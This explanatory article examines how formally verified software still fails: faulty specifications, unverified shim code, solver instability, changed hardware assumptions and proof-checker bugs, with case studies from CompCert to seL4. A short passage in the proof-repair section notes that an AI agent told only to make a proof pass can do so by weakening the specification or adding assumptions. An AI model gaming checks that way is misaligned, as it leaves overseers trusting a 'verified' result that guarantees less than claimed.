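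With the bracket in the wrong place, the formula requires a grant only if `req` is on in every reachable state, rather than whenever `req` is on. If `req` is off in even one reachable state, the formula is true whether or not a grant ever comes.

The quantifier mistake is the hardest to see, because both versions sound like "there is a limit on how long a request waits". In the wrong version, the limit may be different for each request. Each request's own delay can then serve as its limit, so the statement is true of any arbiter that eventually grants every request, even if the waits keep doubling. The corrected version requires a single limit for all requests, but that limit could still be a century. If the engineers need every request granted within ten milliseconds, they can write `∀ r, delay r ≤ 10`, with the delay measured in milliseconds.

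### Why specifications that demand too much usually get noticed

In *Sanity checks in formal verification*, a note on a paper by Orna Kupferman, Reid observes that it is hard to write specifications without leaving things out or specifying too much. These two mistakes affect a proof very differently.

A specification is stronger than another if it accepts only some of the programs the other accepts. If the author writes a stronger specification than intended, a good program may fail to satisfy it, and the stuck proof reveals the mistake. If the author writes a weaker one, every program that satisfies the intended specification still passes, and so do some that don't. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, similarly describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold in a model and would still hold if they were made stronger.

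For assumptions the directions are reversed, because a theorem with a stronger assumption covers fewer cases.

| | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (postcondition or property) | Proof usually fails | Proof succeeds, but wrong programs pass too |
| Assumption (precondition or environment assumption) | Proof succeeds, but covers too few cases | Proof usually fails |

The same wrong symbol can therefore make a proof fail in one place and go unnoticed in another. If `sorted` is defined with `<` instead of `≤`, the proof of `sort` fails when its postcondition uses that definition, as in the earlier example. If only the precondition of `insert` uses it, the proof of `insert` succeeds but no longer covers lists with repeated elements. Verifying `sort` exposes the mistake, because `sort` calls `insert` on lists that may have repeats and so cannot establish the precondition. If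 only unverified code calls `insert`, nothing checks the precondition, and the error can remain undetected indefinitely.

Demanding too much doesn't always show either. Tomb and Joshi describe a Dafny function, `Find`, that should return the position of a given number between two positions `beg` and `end`. Its postcondition is `beg < i < end`, which no whole number satisfies when the two positions are adjacent. Nobody has written the body of the function yet, so Dafny takes the postcondition on trust, and it works like the inconsistent axiom for `pred`. A program that calls `Find` on the list [42, 43] with positions 0 and 1 can "prove" that the element it found is 45. Changing the first `<` to `≤` isn't enough to repair the example, because the call searches for 47, which isn't in the list. The specification also needs a precondition that the number is there:

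```
ensures  beg < i < end && xs[i] == x          // as written

requires 0 <= beg <= end <= |xs|              // corrected
requires x in xs[beg..end]
ensures  beg <= i < end && xs[i] == x
```

An attempt to write the body of the original function would have exposed the problem, because no code could meet its postcondition.

People can also hide a visible error by weakening the specification or adding assumptions until a stuck proof passes. The crudest way is to add the statement `assume false`, after which the verifier accepts everything. Tomb and Joshi's analysis gave 17 warnings about this statement in two of the four code bases, where programmers had used it to avoid difficult proofs. The statement is at least easy to see in the code, whereas an extra condition in a precondition looks like any other.

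Tools can detect many vacuous proofs, but a proof that isn't vacuous may still establish too little. Certora's vacuity check makes sure that at least one input reaches the assertions, but Certora warns that the check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers. The sorting specification without its second half would pass such a check, since every list reaches the requirement that the output be in order. To notice that `lose_all` satisfies this weaker specification, somebody has to remember that sorting should also keep the elements.

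For many systems, nobody has worked out what the specification should require. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes typical conversations in which the firm's verification engineers ask a client whether the specification should allow some behaviour, and the client answers that they haven't thought about that situation. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of the PDF format and found that most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Its finished specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor captured an agreed idea of what they should do. It is easier to prove that a system meets a specification if the specification leaves out such undecided cases, and the proof doesn't show that they are missing.

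## What faults have been found in software that was proved correct?

Most of the errors described so far come from manuals, forum threads and small programs, but several teams have also searched finished, verified software for bugs. Compilers allow the cleanest comparison, because a tester can give the same program to a verified compiler and to unverified ones.

### A verified compiler among eleven

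*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared C compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The C standard leaves the meaning of many programs open, so Csmith generates only programs with a single correct meaning. Each program prints a checksum of its variables at the end. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was probably at fault.

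"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on at least one valid program and compiled another incorrectly without warning.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The first silent error Csmith found in it involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. This is always true, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, but CompCert produced code that returned "false". That bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that reads the source text, which the proof didn't cover.

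Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The model left out this limit, so the proof was valid for a processor with wider instruction fields than the real one. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected the number, so the error did little harm. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

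Csmith's developers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimizes a program, although they had designed the tool to look for bugs there and had found them in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong code from the version of CompCert then in development. Each of the commercial compilers had produced wrong code within a few hours of testing.

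The compilers' bug totals aren't comparable, because GCC and LLVM got most of the testing. Csmith also generated no floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions at the time, so the result doesn't cover them. But on the programs it generated, CompCert's proved optimizations did better than the other compilers' unproved ones.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The protocols for this are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research prototypes: IronFleet, which uses Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which use Rocq.

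The researchers read the code and the specifications, and tested the systems with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of random or malformed inputs. Theirs also duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Unverified code around the proof |
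|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **11** |

The unverified code in the last column, which the researchers call the shim layer, connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs of this kind.

Most of these bugs came from a false assumption about the operating system or the network. For example, Verdi periodically saves a snapshot of its data, but it deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. When a restarting Verdi server couldn't open its snapshot file, it treated the file as missing. A temporary problem, such as too many open files, could therefore make it answer requests as if it had processed nothing before the crash.

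Chapar's bugs came from a false assumption about its environment. Its algorithms assume a reliable network, but the shim layer sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If a packet with an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. The developers replied that their consistency guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. That is true, but it means the guarantee didn't cover Chapar running over UDP.

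One bug is harder to classify because the crash happened in proved code. A Verdi server crashed when another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to fetch the missing entries from it. A function generated from verified Rocq code called itself once for each entry and ran out of stack memory, the space a program uses to keep track of such calls. The proof didn't cover stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a fault of the shim layer's runtime.

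The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, although they searched for more than eight months. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger, have many more users and were searched in a different way. Still, each of these mature systems had at least one protocol bug, while the verified prototypes had none that were known.

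### Wrong specifications around correct code

The two specification bugs caused no failures in the running servers. IronFleet's servers detect a repeated request and carry it out only once, so a client that resends "add 1" after a network failure doesn't add 2. The specification didn't require this. The researchers switched off the check for duplicates by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they knew about the omission and that their definition of consistency doesn't include this property, and they added a comment to the source code to make that clear.

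Chapar's specification bug was in an example program for sharing photos. The program was supposed to check that anyone who sees the message "Uploaded" can also see the photo. Instead, it checked the message a second time, so the check could never fail.

IronFleet's tool bugs were more alarming, because two of them together let any program pass. The build tool read only the error count at the start of the verifier's report, so it missed any notice at the end that the solver had crashed. The solver did crash, because IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries. A crashed solver finds no errors, so the build tool accepted every program, even one that asserted "false". The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs worked correctly.

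*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also reports specification errors as its main finding. It examines a C library from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that other Amazon software, including an encryption toolkit, builds on. AWS engineers had written 169 small proofs for more than 20,000 lines of code. Each proof covers one function and uses CBMC, a tool that checks all of a program's executions up to a fixed size. Priya and colleagues spent a year adapting all 169 proofs to a second tool, SeaHorn, and 153 of them to a third, KLEE.

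They reported no new bugs in the library but several mistakes in its specifications, some at least two years old. One mistake was in the rule for a valid byte buffer. A byte buffer has a capacity and a length (the part in use), and the rule required enough memory for the length instead of the capacity. A buffer with a capacity of 100 bytes, a length of 0 and no memory therefore counted as valid.

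Another specification had "and" where it needed "or", so its condition was never true and the checks that depended on it never ran. CBMC's coverage report showed that the line never ran, but apparently nobody had noticed.

AWS corrected a third mistake, but the new proof was also faulty. The function multiplies two numbers and reports an overflow if the result is too large. The final check in its original proof tested whether *adding* the numbers would overflow. To save time, the engineers had tried only 0 and the largest 64-bit number as the first factor, and the wrong check holds for both. AWS then replaced the check with CBMC's built-in overflow test. But when CBMC analyses the library, the library replaces its own multiplication code with the same built-in test. The corrected proof therefore compares the built-in test with itself and doesn't check any code that runs in practice.

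A similar swap qualifies the claim that the library had no new bugs. The appendix describes a library function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros, but breaks a C rule about reading data under a different type. A compiler may therefore rearrange the code so that it gives the wrong answer. CBMC had never examined this function because the library substitutes another version during verification. Priya and colleagues don't know whether the fault affects any production program.

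AWS reviewed all its CBMC proofs after the first report and fixed numerous other problems. The study suggests that the code had been correct for reasons other than these proofs, such as testing and careful programming. The faulty specifications mattered mainly because a programmer who later broke one of these functions might have received no warning. Fonseca and colleagues had demonstrated this danger by switching off IronFleet's duplicate check. IronSpec, a later tool, tests specifications for such gaps.

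### A bug outside the theorem

In March 2026, Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, announced that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean and proved the result correct. "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input," de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, told his audience. The program was lean-zip, mentioned earlier for its proof that decompression restores the original data. In simplified notation, the theorem was:

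```
forall data level, size data < 2^30 ->
  decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

It covers data smaller than one gigabyte (2^30 bytes), at any compression level. By June, the website of Lean (2026) showed a version with no fixed limit, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size. Both versions describe only what happens to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so neither covers the kind of file an attacker would send, which would not come from a normal compressor.

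kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with such files. The blogger removed the theorems and the documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified, and asked Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two faults elsewhere.

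The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, the sum is too large for 64 bits and wraps round to 23. The program then reads a file of any length into a 23-byte space and can overwrite whatever comes after it. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file triggered the fault, which affected every version of Lean up to that point.

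The second fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The reader used the content size recorded in the archive without checking it. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file.

On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, several readers objected to the blog post's title because neither fault was in proved code. One pointed out that the proof would hold unchanged after both faults were fixed. Another compared the title to announcing that a test suite had proved a program free of bugs and then reporting a bug in a file the tests didn't cover. The blogger replied that the entire binary is a fair target, since a user whose bitcoins are stolen won't be consoled to learn that the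 bug was in the runtime.

The readers were right about the theorem, and the blogger says in the post that both bugs were outside the proofs. But the blogger was answering de Moura's much broader claim. Someone who hears that a compression program is correct for every input will reasonably expect it not to crash on a malformed ZIP file.

### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

The security firm Symbolic Software and the company Cryspen had argued over the same issue a few weeks earlier. Cryspen develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. On 5 February 2026 Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. The firm's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) objects to Cryspen's advertising, which described libcrux as formally verified and promised "the highest level of assurance".

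One of the faults was in hpke-rs, a library that encrypts messages. Each message encrypted with a given key needs a different number, called a nonce. The library's 32-bit counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and repeated nonces, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. The proofs didn't cover this code. Cryspen had attributed an earlier bug to an internal component of libcrux. Symbolic Software accepted that this was technically accurate but argued that it made no difference to users whose encryption had failed.

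Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan responded on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that verified software can still have bugs and that users must test and review the unverified parts. He attributed one recent libcrux bug to his own replacement code for a processor-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and he invited readers to report one. He also said that Cryspen had begun to describe its guarantees more precisely in its documentation.

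Bhargavan's experience with HACL*, an older library he helped develop, resembles what Fonseca and colleagues found. Its developers twice had to correct a specification in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, although the verified sources generate about 135,000 lines.

Symbolic Software accepted the invitation the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), now titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*. It reported three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The simplest one concerns rounding. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, a program computes 3329 · y / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual method is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder:

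```
(3329 * y + 1664) / 2^d          (* as written *)
(3329 * y + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d       (* corrected *)
```

The number 1664 is right for the opposite operation, which divides by 3329, and the author apparently used it for both. With d = 1, the faulty specification expands 0 to 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's claim that the two formulas differ on every input is slightly overstated, because both expand 0 to 0 when d = 11.

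The second error was a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma (a helper statement for a larger proof) that a function extracting 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in one bit.

The program was correct in both places where the specification was wrong, so a complete proof would have failed and exposed the mistakes. According to Symbolic Software, this didn't happen because Cryspen's standard build settings made the verifier accept the proofs of these modules without checking them. No automated run changed the settings to check the false lemma. Cryspen's status page still listed the modules as verified. An unchecked lemma works like an axiom, and this one contradicts the definition of the function it describes, so it could in principle be used to prove anything.

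Neither side's evidence disproves the other's main point. Symbolic Software didn't show that a proved function gives a wrong result, so Bhargavan's statement about verified code still holds in that narrow sense. But if Symbolic Software's account of the build settings is accurate, Cryspen had listed code as verified when no one had checked the proofs. That is a more basic failure than a bug outside the proof, because it would have misled even a customer who read the documentation carefully.

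Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since Cryspen sells high-assurance software and Symbolic Software sells security audits. They also disagree about each other's conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, but later adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient.

Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later raised the total to 13 vulnerabilities. He places most of them, nine, in unverified code and the other four in specifications and proofs (Kobeissi, 2026, *Verification Theatre*). He found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed considerably in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

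### Why the proved part does better

Fonseca and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that one mistake is enough to cause a failure in unverified code. A proved component can violate its intended specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it. IronFleet, the AWS library and libcrux all had faulty specifications, but in the cases described above, the code did what the specification should have required.

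The explanation is weaker if the same misunderstanding causes the mistakes in both the specification and the code. A programmer who misreads a standard may write the misreading into both. The proof will then succeed, and tests derived from the specification won't reveal the error. Csmith avoided this problem by comparing compilers from different teams, so the CompCert result is stronger evidence than a search that relied on CompCert's own specification.

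Developers tend to prove the parts that are easiest to specify, such as a compression routine or an optimization, and leave messier work, such as reading damaged files, unproved. Some of the difference in bugs between proved and unproved code may therefore come from the kind of work the code does. But this can't explain the CompCert result, because the other compilers had bugs in the same kind of optimizations.

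These faults are easier to look for because of where they occur. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools in which they found bugs typically amount to only a few hundred lines of code. They built tests for only these parts, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests miss three, including the stack overflow in Verdi's proved code.

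## What happens to a proof when the system or its surroundings change?

A proof covers one version of a program, checked with one version of a tool under assumptions that seemed right at the time. All of these change during the life of the software. Many changes make the proof fail, which creates work but is not dangerous, because the developers see the failure and can deal with it. The dangerous changes are those that leave the proof passing, because no failure alerts the developers to the problem.

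| Change | Does the proof still pass? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the code or the specification, or upgrades the prover | Often not | Lost time, even if the code is still correct |
| The hardware, the devices or the attackers change | Yes | The guarantee can lapse without anyone noticing |
| The team weakens the specification until the proof passes | Yes | The software still counts as verified, but the proof guarantees less |

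### Why correct code stops passing

Suppose a programmer changes one comparison in the sorting function, so that `insert` tests `x <? y` (less than) instead of `x <=? y` (at most). The function still sorts, but a new number now goes after any equal ones instead of before them. The old proof fails because it treats "x is at most y" and "x is greater than y" as separate cases, and these no longer match the program's two branches. Somebody has to split the proof at "x is less than y" instead, and the rest carries over almost unchanged. This is called proof repair. The specification stays the same, and a person or a program looks for a new proof that the changed code meets it, which can exist only if the change didn't introduce a bug.

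Proofs that rely on an SMT solver can fail after much smaller changes. The solver searches for most of the argument itself, and because no search method works for every problem, it uses heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Renaming a variable or moving a lemma doesn't change the program's meaning, but it can change the order of the search so that the solver no longer finds the proof.

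A small example in Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), *A Deeper Look at Depth*, illustrates how the order can decide the outcome. The solver has to show that three facts contradict one another:

```
for every x, f(x+1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

Applying the first fact to 0, 1 and 2 gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts the third fact. But the solver could keep applying the first fact to 3, 4, 5 and so on forever, so verifiers usually limit the depth of such chains. Everything in the original problem has depth 0 and each application of a general fact adds 1, so the lowest limit that allows this proof is 3.

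Suppose the user adds another general fact, f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x). It produces so many new expressions that the user makes each application count as 3 levels of depth. The solver can now reach f(2) at depth 2 by applying the first fact twice, or at depth 3 by applying the new fact once. If it has recorded depth 2, the last step to f(3) stays within the limit and the proof succeeds. If it has recorded depth 3, that step would exceed the limit, so the solver gives up and returns "unknown", even though the facts are the same.

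### How often proofs are unstable

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how common this is. They collected 17,043 queries, the questions a verifier sends to its solver, from six finished projects. They made 60 variants of each query by shuffling its assertions, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects the query's meaning. The solver, Z3, had 60 seconds for each variant. The researchers called a query stable if at least 95% of its variants succeeded, unsolvable if fewer than 5% did, and unstable in between. They used statistical tests to allow for the limited samples.

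With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. Komodo, a security program written in Dafny, had the highest rate, at 5.0% (103 of 2,054 queries). Its developers had called instability "the most frustrating recurring problem". A partial reimplementation of Komodo that restricted its queries to a simpler logic had only 4 unstable queries out of 773.

These percentages are small, but a project passes only if every query does. If a solver upgrade gave each of Komodo's 103 unstable queries an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 90%.

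Solver upgrades made queries less stable in all three Dafny projects in the study. Across all six projects, 285 queries were stable in a 2019 version of Z3 and unstable in a 2020 version. The researchers traced 192 of them to two of the 1,453 code changes between the versions. One added eight lines and deleted two, and the other added 18 and deleted three. Both changed how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement. Z3's developers had independently found the same two changes and later merged a fix. Giving the solver 150 seconds instead of 60 helped only a little.

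Zhou and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, because developers had repaired the most troublesome proofs before finishing these projects. But *Mariposa* tested only Z3, mostly on projects in Dafny and F*. When *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* applied the same test to projects in Verus, the verifier with fewer built-in axioms, it found no unstable queries among 363 in one project and 5 among 1,472 in another. This may be partly because the solver has fewer facts to search through. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing collections of queries to irrelevant facts.

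*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that upgrading the Z3 solver from version 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 broke proofs in Verus's standard library, in its tests and in six projects that depend on it. The paper's comparison of solvers suggests why upgrades are so disruptive. Z3 solved 98.0% of a set of Dafny queries within a minute, but cvc5, another leading solver, solved only 69.8%. cvc5 was also producing independently checkable proofs, which slows a solver down, but the larger reason is probably that every query came from a project already verified with Z3, whose developers would have rewritten any query that Z3 failed to solve.

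*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) tested both solvers on 60,000 variants from other kinds of program analysis and from a solver competition. In Z3, 8% of randomly chosen model-checking queries were unstable, compared with 29% of queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them. The paper defines instability differently from *Mariposa*, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but it also found that harder queries tended to be more unstable.

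Some of this instability can be fixed inside the solver. Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 to keep the smallest depth at which it has reached an expression, and the change has been part of Z3 since version 5.0. On 55 of the most persistently unstable queries from *Mariposa*, with 100 versions of each, the number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the runs still failed. The result supports the same researchers' earlier conjecture, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, that much instability comes from fixable engineering problems, but only for failures that end in "unknown".

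### Repairing proofs with AI

For users, instability means maintenance work on code that nobody has touched. Quentin Ochem, the chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops tools for the verifiable programming language SPARK, gives an example in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026). Seven years earlier, he had proved that some code for moving data between memory buffers was correct. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the newest prover no longer accepted it. He knew how to repair the proof. He would have to run the prover, find the failed checks, allow more time, and add or adjust assertions that guide the search. He estimated that this would take several days, and he had put it off for years.

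Ochem eventually gave the job to an AI agent, with the code, the tools and his original blog post about the proof. After they discussed strategy, the agent finished in about an hour, most of which it spent waiting for the prover. He then asked it to make the proof easier to check, and it reduced the time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

Proof repair suits an AI agent because the prover checks each attempt and identifies what still fails. If the agent adds a false assertion as a hint, the prover can't prove it, so the mistake does no harm. Ochem's case was favorable, however, because the code was correct and already contained much of the reasoning. AdaCore also has a commercial interest in the result. Other researchers are automating repair without a general-purpose agent. Zhou, Shah and colleagues' *Cazamariposas* diagnoses individual failures caused by irrelevant changes and suggests repairs.

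The prover protects against bad hints, but not against a changed specification or a new assumption. An agent or a person told only to make the proof pass can succeed by changing the specification or adding an assumption, so somebody must check that the repair did neither.

### When the surroundings change

A new network card could invalidate the seL4 kernel's guarantee even though the kernel's code is unchanged and Isabelle still accepts the proof. The proof assumes that no device overwrites the kernel's memory, but the card's driver might let the card do so. According to seL4's developers, someone must verify the drivers of such devices for the proof to apply.

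The kernel developers' published list also includes subtler assumptions. The proof assumes that managing caches and address translation doesn't affect how the kernel behaves, and that the developers identified every condition under which the kernel's own access to memory works normally. They worked these conditions out by hand, and they say that the machine-checked proof doesn't require the list of conditions to be complete.

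The proof that secrets don't leak also has the gap mentioned earlier, because it doesn't cover timing. The proof, originally reported in *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Roughly, the theorem is that if one process holds different secrets in two runs, another process with no right to those secrets sees the same thing in both. In the model, "seeing" includes stored data and the order of events, but not how long a memory access takes.

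On a real processor, the time a memory read takes can reveal a secret. Suppose a spy process fills part of the cache, the processor's small, fast memory, with its own data. A second process then reads one of two memory addresses, depending on whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and its data displaces some of the spy's data. When the spy runs again, it times reads of its own data. The read of the displaced data is slow because the processor has to fetch that data again. This reveals which address the second process read, and therefore the bit, even though the spy never reads that process's memory.

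Speculative execution makes such leaks harder to prevent. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded can remain in the cache. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, use wrong predictions to make a program load data that depends on a secret, even if the program would never do so in a normal run.

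The seL4 developers explicitly left timing out of their proof, and researchers had described cache attacks of this kind years earlier, in 2006. Spectre showed how much this omission mattered. A customer who had considered timing leaks a remote danger now had reason to reconsider, although neither the theorem nor the processor had changed.

*Time Protection* (2018), by Ge, Yarom and colleagues, proposed that the operating system isolate processes in time as well as in memory. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains what this requires. The kernel can give each process its own part of the larger caches, but it can't divide the small caches and prediction buffers in each processor core, so it must clear them whenever it switches processes. It must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next process, because the time spent clearing them could otherwise leak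 information.

Ge's tests showed that this works in practice where the hardware supports it, but much hardware doesn't. The x86 and Arm processors she tested had no instructions for clearing many of the relevant components, so software alone couldn't close some of the leaks. The seL4 researchers therefore argued for a new contract between hardware and software. Together with researchers at ETH Zürich, they now have a processor based on the open RISC-V design that has an instruction, `fence.t`, to clear everything in the core and then wait until a set time. Sison reports that the team is still integrating the necessary proofs into seL4's existing ones. The finished theorem will apply only to processors that meet the contract.

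The surroundings of a kernel also include the programs that run on it. A team verified the main loop of a library for seL4 by assuming that the kernel's system calls meet preconditions and postconditions. Sison points out that nobody has yet proved this assumption. The kernel provably follows its formal specification, but programmers rely on the descriptions in the reference manual, and the proof connecting those descriptions to the specification is still incomplete.

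Attackers are part of the surroundings too. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) gives an example from the Common Criteria security standard. Evaluators may certify a product with known flaws if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than the certified level covers. AI models now reduce both. A certificate comes up for review when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

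Some assumptions are easy to monitor while a system runs, but others are not, such as the assumption that the processor has no undiscovered leaks.

### Weakening the specification to make a deadline

A team can also turn a visible failure into an invisible one. Suppose a faster version of the sorting function accidentally drops repeated numbers. The proof fails, as it should. The evening before the release, a developer changes one line of the specification:

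```
forall l, sorted (f l) /\ Permutation l (f l)    (* before *)
forall l, sorted (f l) /\ incl (f l) l           (* after *)
```

The new second half requires only that every number in the output also appear in the input. The faulty function satisfies it, and so does `lose_all`, which returns the empty list. The developers can still write in the release notes that the sorting function is formally verified.

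Sistany argues that companies adopting verification for existing code will often be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof passes, because otherwise they must fix everything the failed proof has exposed. Shipping a known bug usually requires someone to accept the risk openly, but changing a specification looks like ordinary engineering judgment. Sistany therefore recommends treating every specification change as security-relevant, giving it the same review as a code change, and introducing this rule before the first deadline, when no release is at stake.

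The argument includes no count of weakened specifications. Sistany's evidence about working under pressure is about fixing known vulnerabilities, not writing specifications. Organizations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of actively exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The uses of `assume false` that Tomb and Joshi found in Dafny code are more relevant, but they don't show how often people weaken specifications in less obvious ways.

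Some specifications need weakening, such as the definition of `sorted` that used `<` instead of `≤`, so a reviewer can't reject every weaker specification. But the reviewer can ask which programs pass now that would have failed before, and whether anyone wants them to pass. If the new requirement implies the old one, no program that failed before can pass now. The change to `incl` fails this test, as `lose_all` shows. For preconditions, the old one must imply the new one, so adding the precondition "the list has no repeats" would also fail.

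## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

A reviewer who has approved every line of a specification still relies on the proof checker, which can have its own bugs. A soundness bug lets a proof tool accept a false statement. Researchers usually demonstrate one by proving `False`, which in proof assistants is a statement that should have no proof. Any other statement then follows by the principle of explosion.

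### A small program with the last word

Designers of proof assistants limit this danger by separating the search for a proof from the check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a faulty program or a lucky guess. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper about a Lean project, explains that the kernel of a proof assistant likewise checks only the proof, so users don't need to trust the tools that found it.

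Isabelle enforces this separation through the type system of ML, its programming language. A theorem is a value of a special type, and only the kernel's functions can create such values. For example, one function takes the theorems "if P then Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". A search tool can call these functions in any order. A bug in the tool may make it fail or prove something useless, but can't make it prove something false. Isabelle doesn't have to record the proof steps, although it can produce a record for another program to check.

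Rocq and Lean keep the whole proof as an expression, and the statement it proves is the expression's type. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. The kernel checks the expression much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't pass text to a function that expects a number. If a tool passes the function a proof of R instead of a proof of P, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. The method works only if the kernel checks every argument.

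Rocq's kernel does more than Lean's. It includes a module system for organizing large developments and fast evaluators for proofs that need long computations. A separate program, `coqchk`, rechecks saved proofs without those evaluators. Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel, partly because of recurring reports of soundness bugs in Rocq, and they pointed to independent checkers as a further safeguard. One of these is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

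Even a perfect kernel helps only if it checks the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success when no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. The kernel did check the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, so that was a different problem. The display can also mislead people. Matthias Schmalz, who asked about Isabelle's reliability on its mailing list in 2012, noted that a user could configure the system to read "False" as "True" and then appear to have proved "False".

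### The record before 2026

One estimate for Rocq (formerly Coq) was about one critical bug a year. The developers' own list, *critical-bugs.md*, in the Coq 8.20 documentation has 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones from the roughly twenty years since version 8.0. That is more than two a year, although some entries concern `coqchk` or axioms in the library rather than the kernel.

The largest group, 19 of the fixed bugs, was in the part of Rocq that evaluates and compares expressions. One bug made Rocq confuse different alternatives of a data type that had more than 256. Another occurred because two different Rocq names could get the same translation in OCaml, the language Rocq is written in. As a result, Rocq treated True and False as identical.

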